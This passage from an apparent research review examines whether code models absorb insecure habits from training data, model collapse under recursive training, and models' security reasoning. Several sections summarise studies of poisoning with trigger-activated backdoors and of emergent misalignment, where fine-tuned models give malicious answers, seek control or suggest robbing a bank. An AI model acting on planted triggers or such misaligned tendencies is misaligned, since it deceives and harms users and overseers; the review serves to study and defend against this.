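In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results. They scanned 6 million files from The Stack with CodeQL, collected those with certain vulnerabilities and fine-tuned models to fill in the vulnerable functions. They then took 1,000 projects without these flaws, removed a random function from each and had the models replace it. Their figures suggest that the training significantly increased several dangerous flaws, although they conclude that it did not. These flaws include SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a command on the server.

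| Weakness | Vulnerable answers before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting input without checking it | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| SQL injection | 3.2% | No result |
| Command injection | 0.0% | No result |

Two of the three flaws in the conclusion have no result after fine-tuning. The researchers had found too little vulnerable code to train on for command injection. Cross-site scripting remained rare, but if both percentages refer to all 1,000 projects, vulnerable answers rose from 5 to 23, which is unlikely to be chance. Path traversal became four times as common.

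The difference is partly one of purpose. Tran and colleagues study deliberate attacks, and an attacker who wants a model to write a particular flaw can't rely on a rate of 2% or 14%. But the same figures are evidence that models do learn from insecure public code. Because the training set contained only vulnerable examples, the figures show that a model can learn flaws from public code but don't measure how much it learns when flawed functions make up a few percent of a corpus.

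### Vulnerable examples in the context

Wu and colleagues tested whether models write less secure code after reading vulnerable code. They used 200 real functions covering 75 types of weakness, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw one version or the other and then wrote new code. The vulnerable examples raised the rate of vulnerable output by only 1.0 to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The repaired examples didn't protect the models either, as about 45% of the output was vulnerable whichever version they saw.

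The models get it wrong almost half the time, so the survey's interpretation of this as resilience is generous. The result fits better with habits that one short example is too weak to change.

The small effect may be real. Across the six models, 287 flaws appeared only after the vulnerable examples, and about 187 appeared only after the repaired ones. The survey's statistical test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, but each function appeared in both sets, so a paired test would have been more likely to detect a small difference. Models probably also judged which answers were vulnerable, and the survey's separate test found them mediocre at this. Errors in these judgments tend to hide a real effect.

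*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found a clear effect where Wu and colleagues did not. Its agents worked inside whole applications, which contain many examples of the same habit, and new code has to fit the existing code. Wu and colleagues showed each model one function of at most 2,000 characters. An agent that finds twenty unsafe queries in the shop's project has a much stronger pattern to follow than a model shown one unsafe function.

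### Frequency, context and later training

These results are compatible if a model's habits depend on how often each version of a pattern appeared in its training data, the context in which it appeared, and how developers later trained the model.

The simplest factor is how often public code leaves out a check. If nearly all of it does, a model usually will too. *Broken by Default* (2026) explains models' failures in allocating memory in C this way. But overall frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the GitHub search for path traversal, static analysis flagged only a fifth of the files, whereas 95% of the chatbots' first answers were vulnerable. Part of this gap probably arises because many of the unflagged files were not file servers, but context could also contribute.

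Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 file servers. Of these, 900 belong to large projects, where 5% are unsafe, and 100 are in tutorials, where 90% are unsafe. Overall, 135, or 13.5%, are unsafe. A request for a simple file server with no other context resembles a tutorial, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would write an unsafe one 90% of the time. Inside a large project, the same model would do so 5% of the time. If it always chose the most probable version, the rates would be 100% and 0%. The same corpus could therefore lead to very different test results, depending on whether the prompts resemble tutorials or large projects.

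Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, found that models wrote more secure code when set to choose less probable tokens more often. They think that always choosing the most probable token exaggerates the biases of the training data, while some randomness lets models produce rarer, safer patterns.

In their main experiment, they adapted several older models through further training on about 140,000 Python files that had passed three static analysis tools or that experts had repaired. The best method raised CodeGen2 16B's share of secure answers from 67% to 81%. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead learns a short sequence of numbers that is placed before every request to steer the model. The model must therefore already have been able to write many of the secure versions.

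The push nearly eliminated SQL injection and command injection, where safe code usually has a recognisable form, but it did little for path traversal, where the model has to work out which files a visitor should be able to reach.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, points to a reason ordinary training is bad at teaching security. A secure program and an insecure one often differ by only a few tokens, such as the placeholder that repairs `find_orders`. If 10 tokens differ in a file of 1,000, they are 1% of what the model has to predict, and it can do very well on the other 99% without learning the difference. Training that rewards security can focus on that difference. One such method, SecureVibe, raised coding agents' security scores by 7 to 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and made them slightly better at ordinary programming. The review notes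 that developers of large models filter pretraining data for something like readability but report only whether the code their models write works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this filtering improves security.

Later training can also make a model write less secure code, even if that training includes no code. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on public comments and then tested them on standard programming problems. Compared with the original models, flaws rose by 16% after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, though the code worked as well as before. The study counted flaws with general code checkers, so some may be unrelated to security. Still, insecure output doesn't prove that a model's original training data was insecure, because its developers could have weakened good habits afterwards.

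### Behaviour that somebody planted

Accidental flaws compete with a large amount of safe code. A deliberate attacker can avoid that competition, so data poisoning needs far less material. To measure how much less, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

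The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

A constant number of poisoned documents is less surprising when the trigger is rare. Clean documents hardly ever contain the phrase, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model another response to it. Database queries are different because a corpus contains huge numbers of safe ones. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents of careless code could make a model insecure. The full training set used by Improta and colleagues contained about 220,000 flagged functions, and the model's flaw rate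 stayed close to the share of flagged functions in the data.

The experiment also doesn't show how vulnerable the leading models are. Its largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. An attacker may find it harder to get the documents into a company's training data than to write them. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

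Two studies from 2026 tested whether planted behaviour survives later training, and found opposite trends with model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a planted behaviour survived clean post-training, and more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

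The behaviours are probably too different for a direct comparison. A general preference can affect a model's answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary fine-tuning may correct it. A behaviour that needs a trigger may never appear during clean training, in which case that training won't correct it. Accidental insecure habits are more like the preference, because they show up in everyday requests. This is a reason to expect that later training can reduce them, if it includes tasks where security matters.

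### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Training on insecure code can also affect a model's behaviour outside programming. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a vulnerable answer. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

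*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to depend on an assistant giving harmful code, without warning, to someone who didn't ask for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it doesn't depend on code. Training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance caused more misbehaviour than training them on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal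 model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

That repair may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on the insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The misaligned answers returned when the model's standing instructions resembled a coding task, and they became more frequent as the share of insecure code rose. A safety test made up only of ordinary questions would have missed this.

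Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. One explanation, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that general misbehaviour is easier for a model to learn and more stable than misbehaviour in a single subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open because the competing theories rest on different models and data. It also cites evidence that the results vary with the training material. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

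Ordinary public code differs greatly from the data in these experiments. Every answer in Betley and colleagues' dataset was vulnerable, compared with around 5% of functions in public Python code. Those answers also came from an assistant that was supposed to help, whereas a file on GitHub usually has no assistant in it and no user to deceive. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes on logs of its own coding agent comes closer to the original experiment, especially if nobody checks the logs for vulnerable answers. For public code in general, there is much better evidence that training on it could make models write worse code than that it could make them malicious.

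### The missing experiment

The most direct test of whether models learn insecure habits from public code would be to pretrain several models on corpora that differ only in the security of their code. No one seems to have published such a test. Improta and colleagues came closest, but they changed only the fine-tuning data.

One corpus would contain public code as it is. In a second, researchers would repair the vulnerable functions. Deleting them would be easier, but it would also remove many examples of database queries and password handling, which might make the model worse at those tasks. In a third, researchers would introduce flaws into functions that are currently safe, to see whether the model's flaw rate rises correspondingly. The models would otherwise be the same size and have the same order of training data and the same later training. Each corpus would need several training runs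 with different random starting points, because even two models trained on identical data differ a little.

The measurements would have to avoid the weaknesses of existing studies. Attacking the finished code would be a better test than rerunning the static analysis tool that selected the flaws. The tasks should include both standalone requests and work inside larger projects, since the same model may behave differently in each. The samples would also have to be large, because researchers need about 8,000 independent answers from each of two models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flaw rate of 5% from one of 6%.

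Testing the models before and after post-training would show whether post-training removes any difference between them. If the insecure corpus produces a worse raw model but an equally good finished one, insecure public code poses little risk to companies with strong post-training, but more to people who build on raw open models. If the difference remains after post-training, filtering or repairing the corpus becomes much more valuable. The cost isn't prohibitive for a large lab, since the poisoning study alone involved training 72 models.

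## What happens when code models train on their own output

If a model learns insecure patterns from public code, it can reproduce them in code that is later crawled to train the next model. Researchers have studied this kind of recursive training since about 2023, mostly with prose and images, and have measured whether later models become less accurate or less varied. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether code models write less secure code over several generations, so any answer has to be inferred from those other results.

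### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on a set of Wikipedia articles and had it write a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and so on.

The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original articles in the training data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When every generation was also trained on a random 10% of the originals, the damage was minor. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers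 with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage of collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from a late one, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Some of the error arises because models can't represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect, but even a perfect learner would lose rare patterns by chance. Suppose two of the 1,000 simple file servers in a corpus include an unusual safety check. If a model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 file servers of its own, there is a 13.5% chance that none of them includes the check. In that case, a model trained only on the new set would never see it. Patterns can be lost this way in every generation and can't come back, so eventually only one version of the program remains.

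This process doesn't favour insecure code. In the mathematical form of the example, the chance that a version is the last one left equals its share of the original data. If 10% of database queries are unsafe, there is a 10% chance that all of them end up unsafe and a 90% chance that none do, so the expected share stays at 10%. Loss of variety alone therefore doesn't give us reason to expect more vulnerabilities. But it would make any surviving flaws more uniform, which helps attackers use one attack in many places.

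Models trained on their own output also take a very long time to lose a common pattern by chance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text. Random loss therefore mainly threatens safeguards that few programs use, and hardly affects anything as common as a safe database query.

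### Adding to the old data or replacing it

The run in which perplexity rose to 28 used no human text after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier data with keeping all of it. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated an equally large set of new stories, which either replaced the old set or was added to it.

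With replacement, the error on test stories kept rising. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large pile of purely new ones. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment contained no human text at all. What mattered was that the starting data stayed in the mix.)

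The researchers also proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded for simple linear models. Suppose that training on one generated dataset adds one unit of error. With replacement, every generation adds another unit, so the tenth model has ten units of error. With accumulation, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/i². After ten generations the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this bound applies well beyond linear models.

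Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses but kept their main features.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that replacement is unrealistic because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They expect no catastrophic loss of accuracy in large models, but they do expect some rare material to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

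*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict this. It concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that adding more data stops helping, even if all the rest is real. In the paper's simplest model, when the dataset is very large, the synthetic part leaves an extra error of about p²D, where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. More data of the same mixture never removes this error. But the error is only one ten-thousandth of D when p is 1%, compared with a quarter of D when p is 50%.

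The two results are compatible, since one gives an upper bound on the error and the other a lower bound. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and some of them conflict. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, so an error that levels off could still count as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable, and recovery nearly impossible, when models train only on synthetic data. However, a company that kept an old corpus could still train a new model on it.

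Public code mostly accumulates because old repositories stay online, but some of it is replaced. If a coding agent rewrites a person's file, a crawl that saves only the latest version, like the one behind The Stack v3, collects only the agent's version. Public code also mixes the output of many companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of training on such a mix.

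### Ten generations of Python

Evertz and colleagues ran the replacement experiment with code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 Python samples. It then wrote a new set of the same size, and they trained the next model only on that. They repeated this for ten generations. (The name of the original dataset suggests that a model had written those samples too.)

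They report only the perplexity of each generation's output, as measured by the first fine-tuned model. Both the average and the spread rose over the generations, so the code became steadily less like what the first model would have written. The researchers didn't test whether the code worked or contained vulnerabilities, and perplexity doesn't measure either. If the first model usually wrote the unsafe version of `find_orders`, a later switch to the safe version would also raise perplexity. They kept no original data, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens with mixed corpora.

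The same paper reviewed 72 studies from leading security and software engineering conferences. Ten trained models on model-written data, and none of the ten discussed the risk of collapse.

### Five rounds with and without review

Song and colleagues tested whether reviewing the code prevents the decline. They used four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model answered programming prompts from a fixed pool, a filter chose 5,000 of the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five ways of choosing:

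- Accept everything.
- Accept only code that compiles.
- Accept only code that satisfies fixed rules on length and repetition.
- Generate 20,000 answers and keep the quarter with the lowest perplexity according to the model itself.
- Generate 20,000 answers and keep the quarter that the model rates highest, based on how much more probable it finds the verdict "good" than "bad".

The compiler and the fixed rules are external filters that stay the same when the model changes, but the model's perplexity and ratings shift with every round of training because they use the model to evaluate its own output.

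One formula describes all of these filters:

q(c|x) = p(c|x) r(x,c) / Z(x)

Here x is a task and c is a possible answer. The model writes that answer with probability p(c|x), and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(x,c). The reviewer accepts a share Z(x) of the model's answers to the task. The result, q(c|x), is the answer's share of the code the next model learns from.

Suppose a model writes the order lookup unsafely 10% of the time, and a reviewer accepts half of the unsafe versions and 90% of the safe ones. Then Z, the fraction of all versions accepted, is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. Unsafe versions make up 0.05 / 0.86, or 5.8%, of the accepted code, which is over two fifths less than the original 10%.

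If the reviewer approves everything, r and Z are both 1, and q equals p, so the next model learns from the same mixture that the current one writes. Rejecting a lot of code doesn't help unless the reviewer rejects some kinds more than others. If it accepts a random 30% of both versions, 10% of the accepted code is still unsafe. A model that judges its own work may drift towards q = p because it tends to rate the kind of code it writes highly. It can even raise the unsafe share, from 10% to 11.1% if it accepts 90% of the unsafe versions and 80% of the safe ones.

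An outside filter can be just as useless for a particular flaw, as the compile check is for the one in `find_orders`.

### Every model got worse

The study's main tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, consist of short Python problems with automatic checks. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at the start and after five rounds.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compiles | Fixed rules | Own perplexity | Own rating |
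|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B, HumanEval+ | 17% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37% | 4% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| StarCoder2 3B, HumanEval+ | 27% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval+ | 29% | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| SantaCoder 1.1B, MBPP+ | 29% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 58% | 8% | 13% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
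| StarCoder2 3B, MBPP+ | 49% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP+ | 39% | 21% | 9% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

Every run ended far below its starting point. For three of the four models, self-review using the model's own ratings beat the outside filters and gave the best final HumanEval+ score. On MBPP+, self-review never gave the best score, and two models did best with no filter.

The ranking of the filters probably means little. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and each published score is a whole number of problems out of 164, as it would be with one answer per problem, although the paper describes sampling 200. In three cases the models' own ratings beat the better outside filter, but only by four or five problems.

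A side experiment also suggests that the results vary a lot by chance. Qwen2.5-Coder retained 23% of its HumanEval score with the intact compile filter, 4% when the researchers randomly reversed 5% of the filter's decisions, and 26% when they reversed 20%.

The decline is much too large to be chance, but repeated generations may not be the main cause. With no filter, SantaCoder fell from 17% to 9% on HumanEval+ in the first round and lost only two more points over the next four rounds. StarCoder2 and Code Llama also had more than half of their total decline in the first round. A single round of training on 5,000 narrow samples caused much of the decline. Training on 5,000 human-written samples might have caused some of it too, but the paper reports no such control.

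In one comparison, adding fresh data didn't prevent the decline either. A model trained on execution-filtered code kept 25% of its starting score, and one that also received 5% fresh, verified code kept 18%, though the fresh-code result comes from a single run. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data, but they used prose and a different kind of test.

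There is better evidence that self-review lost its ability to tell good code from bad. After five rounds, about 90% of the Qwen2.5-Coder answers that the compile filter accepted passed a lenient execution check. Only 32% of the answers the model selected itself passed, about the same as the 33% with no filter. The self-rating filter never approved everything, because it always kept only the quarter of answers that the model rated highest.

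The check was lenient because it passed programs that stopped when an import failed. In one set of accepted samples for which the paper gives details, 76% stopped that way and only 12% ran without error. Some of the failed imports may have named invented packages, but the paper doesn't separate these from real packages missing on the test machine.

None of these results measures security, although an appendix lists security among the properties of good code. The loss of correctness may limit the danger, because people seldom deploy code that fails on ordinary inputs, and developers would quickly notice a model whose correctness had dropped from 37% to 4%. Security would suffer more if successive models kept passing their tests while the rate of security flaws in their code rose.

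### When flaws would compound

A general version of the earlier example of unsafe queries shows what would have to happen for the flaw rate to keep rising. The numbers are again invented for illustration. Let h be the share of human-written queries that are unsafe, and m the share of the current model's queries that are unsafe. Let a be the share of the next training corpus that the current model wrote. The amplification factor k is how often the next model writes the flaw, compared with how often the flaw appears in its corpus. Then

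m(next) = k[(1 − a)h + a·m]

The part in square brackets is the flaw rate of the mixed corpus. To find where the process settles, set m(next) equal to m and solve for m:

m = k(1 − a)h / (1 − ka)

This works only if ka is below 1. The distance from the final value is then multiplied by ka in each generation, so a few generations are usually enough to get close. The table assumes that 10% of human queries are unsafe and that the first model learned only from human code.

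| Unsafe queries | a = 50%, k = 0.6 | a = 50%, k = 1 | a = 50%, k = 1.2 | a = 90%, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6.0% | 10% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Second model | 4.8% | 10% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Third model | 4.4% | 10% | 13.9% | 16.5% |
| Fifth model | 4.3% | 10% | 14.6% | 21.7% |
| Eventually | 4.3% | 10% | 15.0% | No limit |

In the last column, ka is 1.08. Each increase in the flaw rate then causes a slightly larger one in the next generation, and there is too little human code to stop the growth. The formula gives a flaw rate above 100% at the twentieth model, which is impossible, so k would have to fall before then. With k at 1.2, this growth happens only if AI wrote more than 83% of the corpus. If AI wrote half of it, k would have to exceed 2.

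In practice, k would vary. The reviewer that cut the unsafe share from 10% to 5.8% would lower k from 1 to about 0.6. It also depends on how the model chooses tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that makes output less random, a model choosing between two tokens squares the odds, so a 10% chance of choosing the unsafe one falls to about 1%, while a 60% chance rises to about 69%. That puts k far below 1 for flaws that most programmers avoid and above 1 for flaws that most of them commit. Recursive training could then nearly eliminate unsafe database queries while making unsafe file servers more common, and a single average would hide both changes.

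The closest thing to a measured k is the ratio of 1.17 from Improta and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, but the experiment doesn't isolate amplification. It also covers only one generation, so nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same in the next.

Keeping old code in the training corpus greatly slows the growth of a consistent bias but doesn't stop it. With the same numbers, suppose each model adds as much code to the corpus as people originally wrote, and k is 1.2 throughout. If new code replaces old code, the tenth model writes 62% of its queries unsafely. If all the code accumulates, the tenth model writes about 17% unsafely, but the rate never levels off, and the hundredth model writes about 27% unsafely. The proofs about accumulation concern random errors, which partly cancel out, unlike a bias that always points the same way.

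### How developers build current models

The code experiments differ from the way companies train their main models. Song and colleagues kept fine-tuning the same model, so the damage from one round carried over into the next. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model, as of March 2025, whose developers had started from its predecessor's parameters. They also point out that developers have added to their training sets rather than replacing them. Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, restarting from one base model at every step and adding each batch of checked synthetic data to all the earlier batches.

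Developers also filter far more than 5,000 samples, and they check more than whether the code compiles. Removing near-duplicates is especially useful because it keeps a template that a model has repeated thousands of times from being counted thousands of times.

Seed-Coder uses a model to score code quality, which is a form of AI review. This isn't strictly self-review, because the scoring model didn't write the corpus. But if its preferences resemble those of the models that did write the code, its scores could favour their coding patterns in a similar way.

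Another proposal is to identify synthetic content, an approach *Context Collapse* (2026) calls provenance filtering. This is unpromising for code at present, because a filter based on the best detector Horikawa and colleagues tested would discard more human work than AI work.

Developers also make synthetic code on purpose, and they can check it by running it. SelfCodeAlign, a 2024 method that Song and colleagues describe, has a model write programming tasks and answers, then trains the model on the answers that pass when executed. In the formula, r is high for programs that do the job and low for those that don't, a distinction a compiler can't make.

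Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, and it makes unsuccessful answers less probable as well as successful ones more probable. It has made models much better at programming. DeepSeek-R1, which learned from automatically checkable rewards, reached the 96th percentile in competitive programming on Codeforces. Training on its own output therefore doesn't have to make a model worse. The outcome depends on whether the check on its answers adds information that the model didn't already have.

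A functional test usually adds no such information about security, so it leaves k about the same for a flaw like the one in `find_orders`. An execution filter could also hide the kind of decline that Song and colleagues observed, because it would keep correctness high even if the flaw rate rose. Developers can change this by adding attacks to the tests or rewarding secure code.

### What developers don't disclose

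Outsiders can't estimate a or k for the leading commercial models. Evertz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* lists training sources only for models whose makers explicitly state them. Even a list of sources leaves out most of the inputs to the flaw-rate model. Companies seldom publish how much of their code corpus AI wrote, whether they remove their own models' output, whether they scan for vulnerabilities, or what they check in synthetic code besides whether it works.

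Prompting the finished models doesn't fill the gap. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first halves of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from public C and C++ projects, many of them well known. No model completed any of them even approximately. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the models hadn't trained on that material, but it is weaker than they suggest, because a model can learn a habit from a file without being able to reproduce the file. Evertz and colleagues expect the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act to improve disclosure, but to estimate k, researchers would need to know how common a flaw was in the filtered corpus and how often the finished model writes it.

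## Whether newer models reason worse about security

Outsiders can't see what a commercial model was trained on, but they can test how it handles security. If AI-written code in the training data is making models worse, newer models should score lower than older ones. Whether they do depends on which of three abilities a test measures. The first is writing the safe version of `find_orders` when nobody has mentioned security. The second is recognising the flaw when shown the function and asked whether it is safe. The third and hardest is finding and repairing the flaw in someone else's million-line program.

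### Writing secure code by default

The first ability has improved slowly. Veracode's average pass rate rose from 55% to 62% between July 2025 and October 2026, and some of that rise may come from a change in which models were tested.

In tests on whole projects, models produce working code more often than secure code. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran four recent models on the 186 Python tasks of the SusVibes benchmark. The table gives averages over three coding agents.

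| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82% | 21% |

If the patches that passed the security tests also worked, only 25% to 30% of each model's working patches were secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote working code nearly twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini, but its working code was no more likely to be secure. The models differ in size and maker, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. It does suggest that a model can get much better at writing working code without a larger share of that code being secure.

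### A test that uses proofs

*Broken by Default*, from April 2026, compares how well models write secure code with how well they recognise insecure code. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux gave seven models 500 programming requests each, such as a request for a C function that reads n whole numbers and returns them as a list. None of the requests mentioned security. An analyser called COBALT searched the 3,500 answers for suspicious lines and turned some of those lines into formulas for Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

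This line, which reserves memory for n numbers, is typical of what it flagged:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program requests 4n bytes. COBALT assumes the result must fit in 32 bits. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and anything above it wraps around, counting again from zero. Z3 then searches for a value of n for which the wrapped result is smaller than n. One solution is 1,073,741,825, because four times that is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program would reserve space for a single number and then write more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

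COBALT found flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers, and Z3 supplied a specific dangerous value for 1,055 answers. The flaw rate was 87% for integer arithmetic tasks and 25% for cryptography tasks.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the assumptions in its formula. On most current computers, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so the multiplication above wouldn't wrap at that value. Z3 can also use any value of n, whereas a real attacker may have no way to supply the one it finds. Blain and Noiseux turned seven flaws into working tests, and six caused the expected failure, but the seven were selected rather than drawn at random. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes COBALT, and they left out the strongest models of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence about how the newest models write code.

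Asking for secure code barely helped. In a smaller test of 50 requests to each of five models, an instruction to follow security best practice lowered the number of flawed answers from 162 to 152 out of 250 (64.8% to 60.8%), a difference that could easily be chance. Mistral Large's flaw rate fell by 12 points and GPT-4o's by eight, while Llama 3.3's rose by two, which is a single answer. The instruction made essentially no difference to memory allocation, even though it included guarding against this kind of overflow.

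### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models correctly classified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. They evidently had some of the knowledge needed to avoid the flaws but hadn't used it while writing.

When a model writes a function, it tends to continue it the way such functions usually continue, and most public C code leaves out the overflow check. A request for a review makes text that mentions missing checks more likely. The same parameters can support both. A low score for writing code therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason about security. Training on careless examples could make a model write worse code but leave it able to explain what is wrong with that code.

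But the 78.7% probably overstates how well the models recognise flaws. The review included no safe programs, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, as Mistral Large did.

Le and colleagues tested AI judges on both secure and insecure code from CWEval, a set of 119 security tasks. GPT-5.2 flagged 72% of the insecure cases but also 50% of the secure ones. If 10 of 100 changes to a project are insecure, a reviewer with those rates raises about seven correct alarms and 45 false ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 67% of the time overall, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2 and 60% for GPT-5-mini, so there is little sign of rapid progress in judging code by reading it.

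GPT-5.2 did much better, with 88% accuracy, when it was given a record of what the program did under attack. The record shows one thing the program did, so the model doesn't have to work out everything it might do from the code's text.

### Finding flaws in real software

Models have improved fastest at finding flaws, probably in large part because they can run programs. An agent can try an attack, see whether the program crashes, and discard the guess if it doesn't.

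Models found under 20% of the known memory flaws in CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, where models must discover flaws in complex programs and demonstrate them, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%.

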